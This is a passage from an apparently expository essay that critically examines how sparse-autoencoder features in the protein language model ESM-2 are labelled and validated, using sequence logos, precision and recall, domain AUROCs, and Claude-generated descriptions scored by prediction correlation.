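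A sequence logo turns this alignment into a picture. Each column becomes a pile of letters whose total height, in bits, is the column's information content. Nainani and colleagues take the formula from Schneider and Stephens (1990). In its standard form, for column $i$ of an alignment of $n$ sequences,

$$R_i = \log_2 20 - (H_i + e_n), \qquad H_i = -\sum_{b} f_{b,i} \log_2 f_{b,i}, \qquad e_n = \frac{1}{\ln 2}\cdot\frac{20-1}{2n}$$

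and the letter for amino acid $a$ has the height

$$h_{a,i} = f_{a,i}\, R_i$$

Here $f_{a,i}$ is the fraction of windows with amino acid $a$ in column $i$, and the sum runs over all twenty amino acids $b$. (The preprint has $f_{a,i}$ inside the sum too, which is a misprint.) $H_i$ is the entropy of the column, which is zero when every window has the same amino acid and $\log_2 20$, or 4.32 bits, when all twenty are equally common. The last term, $e_n$, corrects for sample size.

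Suppose that, two positions after the peak, 80 of the 100 windows have isoleucine (I), 10 have valine (V) and 10 have leucine (L). The entropy is 0.92 bits and the correction is 0.14 bits, so the column is $4.32 - 0.92 - 0.14 = 3.26$ bits tall. The I takes up 80 per cent of that height, or 2.61 bits, and the V and L are 0.33 bits tall each. If all 100 windows had isoleucine, the I would be 4.18 bits tall.

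The formula treats all amino acids as equally common. In Swiss-Prot, leucine makes up nearly 10 per cent of the residues and tryptophan only about 1 per cent. A column of tryptophans is therefore far more surprising than a column of leucines, but the logo gives both the same height. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* avoids this by measuring how far each column departs from the background frequencies.

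### What five or ten windows can support

The correction matters because every column looks conserved in a small sample. Five windows can put at most five different amino acids in a column, so without the correction, a column with no repeated letters would still be 2 bits tall. With ten windows, such a column would be 1 bit tall.

| Windows | Correction (bits) | Height of a fully conserved column (bits) | Lowest plausible true frequency |
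|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.74 | 1.58 | 55% |
| 10 | 1.37 | 2.95 | 74% |
| 20 | 0.69 | 3.64 | 86% |
| 100 | 0.14 | 4.18 | 97% |

For a residue that every window shares, the last column gives the true frequency at which such a perfect run would still occur 5 per cent of the time. If all five of five windows have an isoleucine, the feature's strong peaks might still have one only slightly more than half the time. If all of a hundred windows have one, exceptions among the strong peaks are probably very rare.

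The correction is an approximation, and a poor one for very small samples. For five sequences the formula gives 2.74 bits, but the average over every possible draw of five from twenty equally common amino acids is 2.19 bits. The formula also assumes that the sequences are independent, and the five HRD windows counted as three independent sequences at most. For three sequences the formula gives a correction of 4.57 bits, which would give even a fully conserved column a negative height, so it doesn't give a meaningful height for these windows.

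With only five or ten sequences, it is more useful to ask how easily chance could have produced the pattern. In five windows from unrelated proteins, there is about an even chance that at least one of the 20 columns around the peak has the same amino acid in a majority of the windows. With ten windows, that chance falls to roughly 1 in 200, and with a hundred it is negligible.

But a column in which all five windows agree would occur by chance in only about one in 2,000 such alignments. So in a small alignment of unrelated proteins, it is reasonable to ignore majorities and take only unanimous columns seriously. If the proteins are related, as the kinases were, even those columns may match because of shared ancestry.

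### The columns that vary

Eight of the eleven columns in the HRD alignment were invariant. Nainani and colleagues report that in the layer 4 logos, only the fixed residue of each motif is highly conserved. This is the strongest part of their result, because a column of isoleucines with a mixture of amino acids on both sides is hard to explain by inheritance. The isoleucine is therefore probably related to the feature.

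Random sampling only partly explains why the layer 4 windows come from unrelated proteins. It thins out the near copies in Swiss-Prot, because the sample contains fewer than 2 per cent of the database, but it doesn't change the proportions between families. A family that makes up 1 per cent of Swiss-Prot supplies about 100 of the 10,000 sampled proteins, enough to fill an entire logo. If a feature were most active on one such family, the test would produce a logo similar to that of the kinase windows. This doesn't happen with the layer 4 features because their patterns are so simple that unrelated proteins have them too.

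### All candidates pass

Nainani and colleagues counted a label as confirmed if its motif appeared in the logo and accounted for more than half of the information at each position, and all 23 candidates met this criterion.

The threshold is lower than it sounds. A letter's height is its frequency times the height of the column, so its share of the column equals its frequency, and 51 isoleucines in a hundred windows would meet the threshold. If the other 49 windows had an even mixture of the other amino acids, the I would be 0.56 bits tall, about an eighth of its maximum. Nainani and colleagues describe the fixed residues as highly conserved, so most of the labels were probably well above the threshold.

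The perfect pass rate is also less surprising because a feature got a label only if someone had already seen a recurring pattern at the peaks of its top 20 proteins. The test then checked for the same pattern at the peaks of its top 100 proteins in another database. This was useful for catching patterns that came from a few odd proteins or from wishful reading, but it had little chance of catching an error that affects all strongly activating proteins alike.

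The logos for the other features better show how often the method finds nothing. Nainani and colleagues print 24 logos for MetXA, nine of them marked "no motif", and 23 for topoisomerase 2, six of them marked "no motif". Three features appear in both sets, so the 47 logos cover only 44 features. Besides the 23 candidates, six features show a motif that nobody had noted in the viewer, and another 14 show no motif. The motif for one of the six, feature 1712, has an aspartate three places from the active residue.

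Feature 3351 is labeled XL, a leucine one place after the active residue, in the MetXA set, but "no motif" in the topoisomerase set. A feature's logo depends on the feature and the sampled proteins, not on which enzyme led to its selection, so the two logos should be the same, or nearly the same if Nainani and colleagues drew a fresh sample. Most likely, the leucine column is of medium height and someone judged it differently on two occasions. The other two features that appear in both sets, 237 (YX) and 3634 (XXXXG), have the same labels each time.

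The inconsistent labels for 3351 don't affect any other result, since it wasn't one of the 23 candidates. But deciding whether a feature had a motif was evidently a matter of judgement for some features, and one inconsistency among three repeated labels is too little evidence to estimate how many. A fixed rule, such as requiring one amino acid in at least half of the windows, would have given 3351 the same label both times. The label for a borderline feature might still change between random samples, so it would be better to publish the amino acid's frequency as well.

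### Precision and recall

XXI is a very common pattern. Isoleucine makes up about 6 per cent of the residues in Swiss-Prot, so a protein of 350 residues has about 21 isoleucines, and nearly every one has a residue two places before it. The 10,000 sampled proteins should therefore contain around 200,000 places where feature 3788 would be active if it did exactly what its label implies, and the logo shows a hundred of them.

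Two numbers describe how well such a label fits. Let $A$ be the set of residues where the feature's activation exceeds some threshold, and $M$ the set of residues where the pattern is present. Then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|A \cap M|}{|A|}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|A \cap M|}{|M|}$$

Precision ($P$) is the fraction of active residues that have the pattern. Recall ($R$) is the fraction of residues with the pattern that activate the feature. The F1 score is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$.

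Suppose that feature 3788 is active at 50,000 residues in the sample and that 45,000 of them come two places before an isoleucine. Its precision is 90 per cent, far above the 6 per cent that a feature firing at random would reach. But the sample contains 200,000 such residues, so its recall is only 22.5 per cent and its F1 is 0.36.

A logo estimates precision only for the strongest peaks. If 95 of the 100 windows have the isoleucine, precision is 95 per cent at a threshold that only the top peaks pass. The logo doesn't measure recall, because a feature that fires on every isoleucine could produce the same logo as one that fires on one isoleucine in a thousand.

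Recall may well be low for many of these labels. The autoencoder keeps 64 of 4,096 features at each residue, so an average feature can be active at no more than about 1.6 per cent of residues, unless many of the others are never active. XXI is present at about 6 per cent of residues, so a feature of average activity could have a recall of at most about 26 per cent for it, even if it never fired anywhere else. Features differ greatly in how often they are active, and 3788 may be active more often than average, but its activations need to be counted to confirm this.

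The label could be right even if recall is low. The feature might depend on something besides the isoleucine, perhaps a property such as being near the surface. Many different residues can satisfy such a condition, so it would leave no tall letter in the logo. The autoencoder might also have divided the isoleucines among several features. Or the feature might respond to every isoleucine but often rank below the top 64. Comparing the raw scores before TopK at active and silent sites would distinguish this last possibility from the other two.

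The counting would take almost no work, because Nainani and colleagues had already stored the activations of every feature at every residue of the 10,000 proteins. They could find all the isoleucines and look up the activation two residues before each one.

*MotifAE* reports both halves of such a comparison for f27416, a feature of a different autoencoder that responds to motifs at the very end of a protein chain. The feature is active in 96 per cent of 320 proteins known to have such a motif, so its per-protein recall is high. It is also active in 39 per cent of randomly chosen proteins, which a logo made only from its active sites would not show. If one protein in twenty had a motif of this kind, only about 12 per cent of the proteins that activate the feature would have one. The true precision could be higher, since the catalogue of known motifs is incomplete.

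### Two labels that do not fit the input protein

The top hundred windows show what activates a feature most strongly, but they may not include weaker triggers. The two case-study proteins appear to contain such triggers.

Feature 237 has the label YX, so it should be active one residue after a tyrosine. Feature 340 has the label FX, so it should be active one residue after a phenylalanine. In their results for MetXA, Nainani and colleagues list both at residue 366, and both became more active there in the run with two more residues visible. The residue before 366 cannot be a tyrosine and a phenylalanine at once, so at least one label fails at this site. The newly visible residue in this part of the protein was a phenylalanine, which makes YX the likelier failure. (The numbering seems to slip here, since the preprint puts that phenylalanine at 363, three places before 366 instead of one.)

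Tyrosine and phenylalanine differ by a single oxygen atom and often replace each other. Feature 237 may respond to both but more strongly to tyrosine. Its hundred highest peaks would then all follow tyrosines, and the logo would show a tall Y with no sign of the response to phenylalanine. To check, one could make separate logos from windows at high, medium and low activation. If the column gradually changes from pure Y to a mixture of Y and F as activation falls, the label should be "aromatic residue, preferably tyrosine".

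Feature 3544 is labeled C, for a cysteine at the active residue, but in topoisomerase 2 it is listed at residue 32, a tyrosine. Its activation there was higher while the tyrosine was hidden than after Nainani and colleagues revealed it, so the feature was active without a visible cysteine at that position. Cysteine may have been among the model's more likely predictions for the hidden residue, and the feature may partly track those predictions. The logo could not have shown this, because the model processed all 10,000 proteins with no residues hidden.

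### Motifs that do not line up

Nainani and colleagues point out that their test does no multiple-sequence alignment and may therefore miss motifs that are shifted or contain gaps. This hardly matters for the patterns they found, since a single residue at a fixed distance has no room for a gap. It does matter for the features marked "no motif", because some of them may detect shifted or gapped motifs that the test missed.

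A feature can detect a perfectly conserved motif but peak on its first residue in half of the proteins and on its last residue in the other half. Aligning the windows by their peaks then lines up each conserved residue in only half of them. If the rest of the column is a random mixture, a letter that should be 4.18 bits tall shrinks to about 0.6. If the peak is spread evenly over three positions, the letter is about 0.2 bits tall and looks like noise. A "no motif" result can therefore mean that the feature has no fixed sequence pattern, or that it has one but peaks at different positions within it.

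A gap inside the motif has a similar effect. Adams and colleagues found a feature in layer 28, L28/2375, that detects a two-part signal for sending proteins to the cell nucleus. The signal begins with an arginine or a lysine, continues with 10 to 12 residues of any kind, and ends in Lys-Arg-x-Lys. The feature is strongly active at both ends, even though the distance between them varies. A window that reaches ten residues to either side would never include both ends, because they are at least eleven positions apart. A wider window would include both but spread one of them over three columns. Either window would lead to a label for only half of the signal.

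Motif-search programs such as MEME can find a shared pattern without assuming that the peaks line up. *MotifAE* uses another program, GibbsCluster. For each feature, it takes up to 1,000 stretches of 5 to 30 residues on which the feature is active, and GibbsCluster shifts them against one another to find the best shared core of five residues. This procedure can recover a motif even when the feature peaks at different positions within it.

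GibbsCluster shifts sequences to find the arrangement with the most agreement and sets aside those that don't fit, so even random stretches will look somewhat alike. A fair test would run the program on random stretches of the same lengths and measure how much better the feature's own stretches align. In a peak-centred logo, the activations alone determine the arrangement, so an alignment program cannot have produced a tall letter. The method in *MotifAE* also requires features that stay active over at least five residues, and only 6,421 of its 40,960 features did so consistently. A feature that is active on one residue at a time, two places before an isoleucine, would have been excluded at the start.

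## The alpha/beta-hydrolase feature, where the match is a whole domain

The layer 4 features depend on one or two residues, which a sequence logo can show. In later layers of ESM-2, Nainani and colleagues described some features by a protein domain instead. Their main example is feature 2112 of layer 12, which is unrelated to feature 2112 of layer 4. The ten proteins that activate the layer 12 feature most strongly share the alpha/beta-hydrolase domain with the query enzyme, MetXA.

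The alpha/beta-hydrolase domain is a sheet of about eight strands with helices on both sides, usually more than 200 residues long. Most enzymes with this domain use water to break chemical bonds, as lipases do when they digest fat. MetXA has the same fold but instead transfers an acetyl group to homoserine, a step in making methionine.

A logo can't test this label, because the residues that matter could be anywhere in the domain. Nainani and colleagues therefore measured how well the feature's activation separates proteins that have the domain from proteins that don't. They call this the Domain Selectivity Framework.

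### Sorting proteins by one number

The test compares Swiss-Prot proteins that have the domain, according to InterPro, with proteins that don't. Nainani and colleagues matched the two groups for length. They divided the range of lengths into 12 bins, with boundaries at quantiles so that each bin held a similar number of proteins. If a bin contained 200 hydrolases, they drew up to 200 other proteins from the same bin. Without this step, a feature that was simply more active in long proteins would appear to detect any domain that occurs mainly in long proteins.

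Each protein then gets a single score, the mean activation over its most active 1 per cent of residues. The result of the test is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. In words, it is the probability that a randomly chosen protein with the domain scores higher than a randomly chosen protein without it. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the two scores, and ties count half,

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^+ > s^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s^+ = s^-)$$

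Feature 2112 scores 0.994 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.992 to 0.996) on 2,937 proteins with the domain and 2,957 without. A feature unrelated to the domain would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. If we pick one protein from each group at random, the feature activates more strongly on the one with the domain about 994 times in 1,000.

Nainani and colleagues tested 23 pairs of a feature and a domain, 10 from their work on MetXA and 13 from topoisomerase 2. The ten for MetXA were:

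| Feature | Domain in the label | AUROC | Where it fires in MetXA |
|---|---|---|---|
| L12/3035 | WD40 | 0.997 | 181 |
| L12/2112 | alpha/beta hydrolase | 0.994 | 167, 181 |
| L8/2677 | FAD/NAD-binding | 0.983 | 181 |
| L12/3536 | SAM methyltransferase | 0.972 | 181 |
| L8/488 | alpha/beta hydrolase | 0.971 | 315 |
| L12/3794 | SAM methyltransferase | 0.968 | 181 |
| L12/1256 | N-acyltransferase | 0.960 | 181 |
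| L12/2797 | aldolase | 0.929 | 181 |
| L8/2775 | transketolase | 0.921 | 181, 315 |
| L8/2166 | DHFR | 0.860 | 315 |

(The last column lists only the sites that mattered for the contact prediction. The preprint sometimes calls residues 181 and 315 by the numbers 163 and 297, apparently because it mixes two numberings that differ by 18.)

The abstract puts 18 of the 23 pairs at 0.95 or more, but the main text gives 7 of 10 for MetXA and 10 of 13 for topoisomerase 2, a total of 17. The preprint's tables list 7 and 11, so the abstract's total of 18 is correct.

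Nine of the 18 successes concern a single domain, HATPase, which binds and splits ATP. That domain accounts for 11 of the 13 topoisomerase pairs. Nainani and colleagues had not labelled five of the 13 topoisomerase features as important for the contact prediction. Of the 18 pairs left without those five, 14 passed, which is the same success rate of 78 per cent.

Among the failures, the DHFR feature reached 0.86, but the interval is wide (0.82 to 0.90) because Swiss-Prot supplied only 135 proteins for that test. Two HATPase features reached only 0.79 and 0.71. Nainani and colleagues had labelled the first, feature 1597 of layer 16, from its top 20 proteins. Those proteins suggested the domain, but many lower-ranked proteins with the domain score no higher than proteins without it.

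The label may be too broad. Among proteins with the domain, feature 1597 scores higher on longer ones (rank correlation 0.49). Topoisomerases are among the longer ones, so the feature might detect them and their close relatives rather than every HATPase. Ranking the HATPase proteins by score and checking which families score highest and lowest would settle this.

### The mean, the maximum and the top 1 per cent

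Nainani and colleagues also tried scoring each protein by its mean activation and by its maximum. They report that the choice affects the conclusions.

The mean is a poor score for features that fire on few residues. If a feature reaches 10 on four residues of a 400-residue hydrolase and is zero elsewhere, its mean is 0.1. An unrelated protein in which the feature stays at 0.2 over half the chain and is zero over the rest has the same mean, without any sharp peak.

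Taking a protein's maximum activation preserves the peak but favours long proteins, which have more residues where a stray peak can occur. If stray peaks occur at one residue in 1,000, a protein of 100 residues has about a 10 per cent chance of having at least one, and a protein of 1,000 residues has a 63 per cent chance. Matching the two groups for length removes this bias from the test, but ranking a whole database by maximum activation still favours long proteins.

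The top 1 per cent is a compromise. In a protein of length $n$ with activations sorted from highest to lowest as $f_{(1)}, f_{(2)}, \ldots$, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} f_{(j)}, \qquad m \approx 0.01\,n$$

In the 1,000-residue protein, the score averages ten residues, so one stray peak counts for a tenth of its height. A stray peak counts in full in the 100-residue protein but is a tenth as likely to occur, so the two effects cancel on average.

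Nainani and colleagues describe this score as free of length bias, which is nearly true for proteins without the domain. Their rank correlation between score and length lies between −0.13 and 0.12 for all 23 pairs. For proteins with the domain, it ranges from −0.66 to 0.49. The negative values probably come from the same dilution that affects the mean. If the feature reaches 10 on four residues and is zero elsewhere, the score is 10 in a protein of 400 residues but 4 in a protein of 1,000, where the average includes six zeros.

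This probably lowers some of the AUROCs, because the calculation pools the bins and so compares long proteins that have the domain with short ones that lack it. Comparing proteins only within each bin would avoid the problem.

### Eight features with the wrong domain

Only two of the ten features in the table have a label that fits MetXA. The other eight are labeled for domains that MetXA does not have, according to its annotations. Seven of those eight fire at isoleucine 181, as does feature 2112. The eighth, the DHFR feature, fires at threonine 315.

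The way these features were found helps explain why they share a position. Nainani and colleagues searched for activations that affect the predicted contact between two stretches of MetXA, and residue 181 is at the centre of one of those stretches, so the search favours features at that residue. Features also share a position in topoisomerase 2, where all eight of the listed domain features fire at valine 201 and six of them have the correct domain. The search method doesn't explain why a WD40 feature or an aldolase feature should be active in MetXA at all.

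Nainani and colleagues suggest that the model cross-checks related folds. This is plausible for several of the labels. FAD/NAD-binding domains and SAM methyltransferases use different helper molecules, but both have a central sheet between layers of helices, as MetXA does. The aldolase fold also alternates strands and helices, but in a closed barrel. WD40 domains don't fit, because they are propellers made of small sheets, with hardly any helices. N-acyltransferases also have a different fold from MetXA, but both can take an acetyl group from acetyl-CoA, so the resemblance may be chemical.

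High AUROCs don't rule out this explanation. The positive groups for FAD/NAD, SAM methyltransferases, aldolase, transketolase and DHFR together contain about 27,900 proteins, or 4.9 per cent of Swiss-Prot. A feature that responded equally to hydrolases and to all of these, and less to everything else, would still have an AUROC of about 0.976 for hydrolases against randomly chosen proteins. The hydrolase would tie in 4.9 per cent of the pairings and score higher in the rest.

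Alternatively, the features may detect something smaller that these domains share, such as a buried strand followed by a particular turn. *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* offers some support. It reports that ESM-2 recovers predicted contacts best when it receives local windows of sequence, which suggests that the model stores motifs of paired contacts instead of whole folds. A shared strand could make even the WD40 feature respond, but only weakly, because most proteins have strands and the feature still scores higher on WD40 proteins in 99.7 per cent of pairings.

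The labels could also be wrong. More likely than not having the right annotations for MetXA is that a feature's label is too narrow. Someone who sees 20 strongly activating proteins with a SAM methyltransferase domain will name the feature after that domain, even if it responds more weakly to a much wider group. MetXA's annotations might also be incomplete. Simon and Zou found that features can fill gaps in protein databases, so a feature that fires on a protein without the expected annotation isn't always mistaken. A missing annotation is unlikely here, though, because MetXA has a crystal structure, and a propeller or a barrel would be hard to miss.

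Another possible explanation is that part of MetXA's sequence was hidden in both runs. The model may have had too little information to determine the family, so features for several families may have been active at once. If so, features for the wrong families should weaken as more of the sequence becomes visible. When two more residues became visible, the DHFR feature weakened slightly, but the other seven features became more active. This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, though two residues may not be enough to identify the family.

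Finally, some of these activations may mean very little. The autoencoder may keep a few features at a residue only because they slightly improve the reconstruction. But disrupting the mismatched features weakened the contact prediction, so at least some of them must affect the model's output.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The easiest check is to compare each feature's activation in MetXA with its usual level in its own family. Nainani and colleagues list only the change between the two runs, for example a rise of 0.6 for the WD40 feature and 1.52 for the aldolase feature. A rise of 0.6 is a strong response if the WD40 feature typically reaches 1 in WD40 proteins, but a faint one if it typically reaches 20. One could also see where MetXA ranks among the proteins without the domain. If it is near the middle, its activation is ordinary background.

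They also plotted each feature's activation on the complete MetXA sequence. Missing information is the best explanation if the mismatched features are inactive there, but not if they remain active.

Running every feature against every domain in the table, not only the domain in its label, would test the idea of related folds. If the idea is right, the FAD/NAD feature should score hydrolases above proteins with unrelated folds, and the WD40 feature should not. If a smaller element is responsible, the scores should depend on whether a protein has that element, whatever its fold. The most useful negatives for each label are proteins with similar folds, but a random sample contains too few of them to affect the AUROC much.

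Much of the computing is already done for the newer model ESMC, because the feature activations for every protein in its atlas are public, as Hu and colleagues note. Its features differ from those in ESM-2, but the comparison could show whether such mismatches are common.

One could test the local-element explanation by copying the residues around position 181 into an unrelated protein. If the same seven features become active, as the explanation predicts, the surrounding domain isn't necessary to activate them.

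The analysis also needs a control that counts how many features with the wrong domain fire at other residues of MetXA, or at a random residue of a random protein. If the usual number is seven, residue 181 is not unusual.

### Family-specific and generic features

Adams and colleagues had already concluded that ESM-2 represents a protein with a combination of family-specific and generic features. Feature 2112 looks family-specific. An extreme example of a family-specific feature is L28/2472, which is active only on cuticle proteins from insect exoskeletons.

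Adams and colleagues' example of a generic feature responds to disordered regions (stretches without a fixed structure) in many protein families. They also found several generic features for helices, including one for the start of a helix and one for buried helices.

A feature that fires on 70 of a family's 100 members and on 30 outsiders has an F1 of 0.7, the paper's threshold for calling a feature family-specific. This can be a stricter test than an AUROC of 0.95 because F1, unlike AUROC, depends on how rare the family is.

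Suppose 3,000 Swiss-Prot proteins have the hydrolase domain and about 570,000 do not. An AUROC of 0.994 could mean that 0.6 per cent of the hydrolases, or 18 proteins, score below everything else and the rest score above it. A suitable threshold would then give an F1 above 0.99. But the AUROC would also be 0.994 if 0.6 per cent of the other proteins, about 3,400, scored above every hydrolase. They would outnumber the hydrolases, and no threshold would give an F1 above 0.64. Feature 2112 is not this extreme case, because hydrolases fill its top ten, but its AUROC doesn't show how many other proteins rank soon after them.

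The number of family-specific features also depends on the autoencoder. Adams and colleagues found more of them when the autoencoder had more features in total, while the mix of activation shapes stayed much the same. They mention a possible side effect of TopK called feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one. For example, a general helix feature might not activate on the central helix of beta-lactamases because a dedicated feature already represents it. ESM-2 could then contain a general representation of helices that the autoencoder has split up by family.

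### A selective feature may depend on very few residues

A high AUROC for a domain doesn't show that the feature depends on the whole domain. A feature that detected only a few of the family's shared residues could separate the family from other proteins almost as well.

Many alpha/beta-hydrolases have the pattern Gly-x-Ser-x-Gly around the catalytic serine. At typical amino acid frequencies, about 11 per cent of unrelated proteins with 350 residues would contain this pattern by chance. If every hydrolase had it, a feature that gave the same score to every protein with the pattern and zero to the rest would have an AUROC of about 0.945 for the hydrolase domain. One more fixed residue in the pattern would reduce chance matches to less than 1 per cent of proteins and raise the AUROC to about 0.996, slightly higher than that of feature 2112.

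Real hydrolases vary more than this, and we have no direct evidence that feature 2112 detects this pattern. But the domain test could not distinguish a detector of this motif from a feature that combined evidence from the whole fold. The score discards the positions of the active residues, and the feature may depend on other positions anyway.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a clear case of this from Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. One of its features is active on CRISPR spacers, fragments of viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as a record of past infections. When researchers scrambled the spacers, the feature stayed active. When they scrambled the repeats, it went silent. The feature was active on one part of the sequence but depended on another. (One later sentence in the post contradicts this, but the post gives the result of the scrambling twice.)

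The MetXA experiment includes a small version of the same test. Revealing residues 133 and 363 made feature 2112 more active at residue 181, so its activation there depends on at least one residue 48 or more positions away. To find the other residues it depends on, one could scramble the complete sequence 20 residues at a time and record how much the activation at residue 181 falls. If only the stretch around the catalytic serine had a large effect, "alpha/beta-hydrolase domain" would describe the proteins that activate the feature but not what it detects in them.

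## The Nudix box feature, tested by predicting its activation in new proteins

The domain test for feature 2112 works only when a label matches a group of proteins that InterPro already lists. Simon and Zou tested descriptions written in ordinary sentences. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model from Anthropic, describe what activates a feature, and then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would activate on other proteins. Among the examples in their 2024 preprint, the highest score went to feature 9390 of the smallest ESM-2. Claude described it as activating on the Nudix box, a motif of the enzymes called Nudix hydrolases, and the predicted and true activations had a correlation of 0.98. (The preprint's main text calls the feature 939, so one of the two numbers is presumably a misprint.)

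### The motif

Nudix hydrolases cut molecules that consist of a nucleoside diphosphate linked to some other group, x, and their name abbreviates that phrase. Two of the best known, MTH1 in humans and MutT in the bacterium *E. coli*, destroy oxidised nucleotides before the cell can build them into DNA. The Nudix box is 23 residues long, and the standard pattern restricts nine of its positions:

```
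pattern        G x x x x x E x x x x x x x R E U x E E x G U

human MTH1     G K V Q E G E T I E D G A R R E L Q E E S G L
E. coli MutT   G K I E M G E T P E Q A V V R E L Q E E V G I
```

Here x is any residue and U is leucine, isoleucine or valine. The glutamates (E) towards the right bind the metal ions, usually magnesium, that the reaction requires. Even though one enzyme is human and the other bacterial, they have the same residue at 13 of the 23 positions, including five where the motif allows any residue.

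According to Simon and Zou, the feature activates on a single residue at a conserved position in the Nudix box. All but one of the strongly activating proteins have the Nudix box label in Swiss-Prot. Aligning these proteins at their activation peaks should therefore show the seven fixed letters in their usual columns. As with the kinase windows, though, the alignment wouldn't show which of those letters the activation depends on.

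Swiss-Prot probably contains no chance copy of the full Nudix motif, since at typical amino acid frequencies the pattern would begin at about one position in 3.5 billion. We therefore can't use chance copies to test the feature, as we could with H-R-D. Only writing the box into an unrelated protein would show whether the motif alone is enough to activate the feature.

### From a sample of proteins to a score

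The test has five steps.

1. Record the feature's maximum activation in each of the 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins that set its scale from 0 to 1.

2. Divide the scale into tenths. Take ten proteins from the top tenth and two from each of the others, and add ten random proteins on which the feature is silent. This comes to about 40 proteins.

3. Give Claude a table with each protein's Swiss-Prot record, its maximum activation, and the positions and amino acids of its active residues. Claude writes a detailed description of the feature and a one-sentence summary.

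4. Give Claude the description and the records of a new set of proteins with the same mix of activation levels, but without the activations. Claude fills in a number from 0 to 1 for each protein.

5. Compare the predictions $p_j$ with the true maximum activations $a_j$ using the Pearson correlation,

$$r = \frac{\sum_j (p_j - \bar p)(a_j - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_j (p_j - \bar p)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j (a_j - \bar a)^2}}$$

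where $\bar p$ and $\bar a$ are the averages. The correlation is 1 if the predictions rise in a straight line with the true values and about 0 if they are unrelated.

Simon and Zou did this for 1,200 randomly chosen features, leaving out any with fewer than 20 proteins in the top three tenths. The median correlation was 0.72. Apart from the Nudix feature, their examples range from about 0.7 to 0.85:

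| Feature | What it activates on, according to Claude | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 9390 | Nudix box | 0.98 |
| 2469 | barrel proteins in bacterial outer membranes | 0.85 |
| 10091 | catalytic region of N-acetyltransferases | 0.83 |
| 9047 | sugar-nucleotide binding sites in glycosyltransferases | 0.80 |
| 4616 | glycines, above all in collagen repeats and GTP-binding motifs | 0.76 |
| 8704 | catalytic motifs of protein kinases | 0.75 |
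| 1503 | outer loops of TonB-dependent transporters | 0.73 |

The prediction test can expose a description that is too broad, which an alignment of top proteins can't do. Every protein in the alignment activates the feature, so a description of any property they share will fit. For example, "activates on enzymes that bind magnesium" would fit every Nudix hydrolase. In the prediction test, that description would lead Claude to predict high activation for other magnesium-binding enzymes, including ones that don't activate the feature, and the correlation between predicted and actual activation would fall.

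How often this happens depends on the silent proteins. There are only ten, chosen at random, and most will have nothing to do with nucleotides or even magnesium. A harder test would include proteins that resemble Nudix enzymes but lack a working Nudix box. Inosine triphosphate pyrophosphatase, for example, also cuts nucleotides between their phosphates, but it has a different fold and no Nudix box. One end of the DNA-repair enzyme MutY has a fold like MutT's, but it has no working box and doesn't cut nucleotides this way.

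### How good is 0.72?

The mix of activation levels makes the scores easier to interpret, because we can work out what some very crude predictions would achieve. Suppose the test set has exactly the planned mix, with each protein in the middle of its tenth:

| Prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 1 for any protein that activates the feature at all, 0 for the rest | 0.71 |
| 1 for the ten strongest proteins, 0 for the rest | 0.75 |
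| 1 for proteins above 0.5, 0 for the rest | 0.92 |

A description that picked out the ten strongest proteins but was useless for all the others would beat the median. So a correlation of 0.7 or 0.8 shows that the description contains information, but it may be of little use for predicting activations in the lower two-thirds of the range.

The Nudix feature's score of 0.98 is higher than any yes-or-no prediction could reach with this mix. Either Claude also predicted degrees of activation very well, or the mix was different. The second explanation seems more likely, because the preprint's density plots show distinct clusters of high and low activations. A feature that is strong on one family and inactive elsewhere may have few proteins at intermediate levels, and with most of those missing, a simple "Nudix or not" prediction would score close to 1.

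### The answer in the record

Claude saw nearly all of each test protein's Swiss-Prot record, including its name, family, function, sequence, and labelled domains and motifs. Swiss-Prot's labels include "Nudix hydrolase" for a domain and "Nudix box" for a motif, so Claude could get most of the answers right by looking for the word "Nudix", without reading the sequence.

The result still shows that the Swiss-Prot label predicts the feature's activation, but it is much weaker evidence that the description matches a sequence pattern. A stricter test would give Claude only the sequence. It would be even better to search the test sequences for the pattern with a short program, because Claude's general knowledge of proteins could not then affect the result.

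The test proteins may also be related to the ones Claude used to write the description. Simon and Zou do not describe splitting the proteins by sequence similarity. Swiss-Prot contains RppH, a Nudix hydrolase that trims bacterial RNA, from many species, so both sets could include near copies of it.

In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) reduce this problem by grouping Swiss-Prot proteins at 30 per cent sequence identity and sampling at most one protein per group. They also object that descriptions written by language models depend on what has already been published about the top-activating proteins.

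### One number per protein

The correlation does not depend on where in a protein the feature activates. Claude's description of the Nudix feature mentions the metal-binding residues, but the correlation would be the same if the feature activated on the glycine at the other end of the box instead.

Of three kinase features in the same preprint, one activates on a helix and a strand just before the catalytic loop, and the other two activate at different places near the loop. Each feature's activation exceeds 0.8 on the proteins that activate the others most strongly. The description "activates on protein kinases" would therefore predict all three about equally well, without distinguishing the sites where they activate.

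Setlur and colleagues test their annotations residue by residue. For sequence motifs, they run the motif-search program MEME on windows around strongly active residues and turn the resulting alignment into a scoring rule. A stretch of $w$ residues beginning at position $i$ gets the score

$$S(i) = \sum_{k=1}^{w} \log_2 \frac{p_k(x_{i+k-1})}{q(x_{i+k-1})}$$

where $p_k(x)$ is the frequency of amino acid $x$ in column $k$ of the alignment and $q(x)$ is its background frequency. (The base of the logarithm only changes the units.) If 95 per cent of the windows have glutamate in some column, a glutamate there adds about 3.8 to the score. An alanine found in only 0.5 per cent of the windows subtracts about 4. The alignment has then become a prediction of where the feature will be active.

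They measure success by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds. Because a feature is typically active on about 1 per cent of a protein's residues, random scores give an area of only about 0.01. When they compare whole proteins with InterPro labels, shuffled data give a median F1 of about 0.5. A modest score for residues is therefore well above chance, while a higher score for whole proteins can be close to it.

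In layer 4, about 78 per cent of features had a sequence motif that predicted their active residues significantly better than shuffled positions. The share that detect interesting motifs may be lower, since a feature that activates on every glycine would pass this test easily. The same procedure can use the shape of the protein's backbone instead of its amino acid sequence.

### Reading only the strongest proteins

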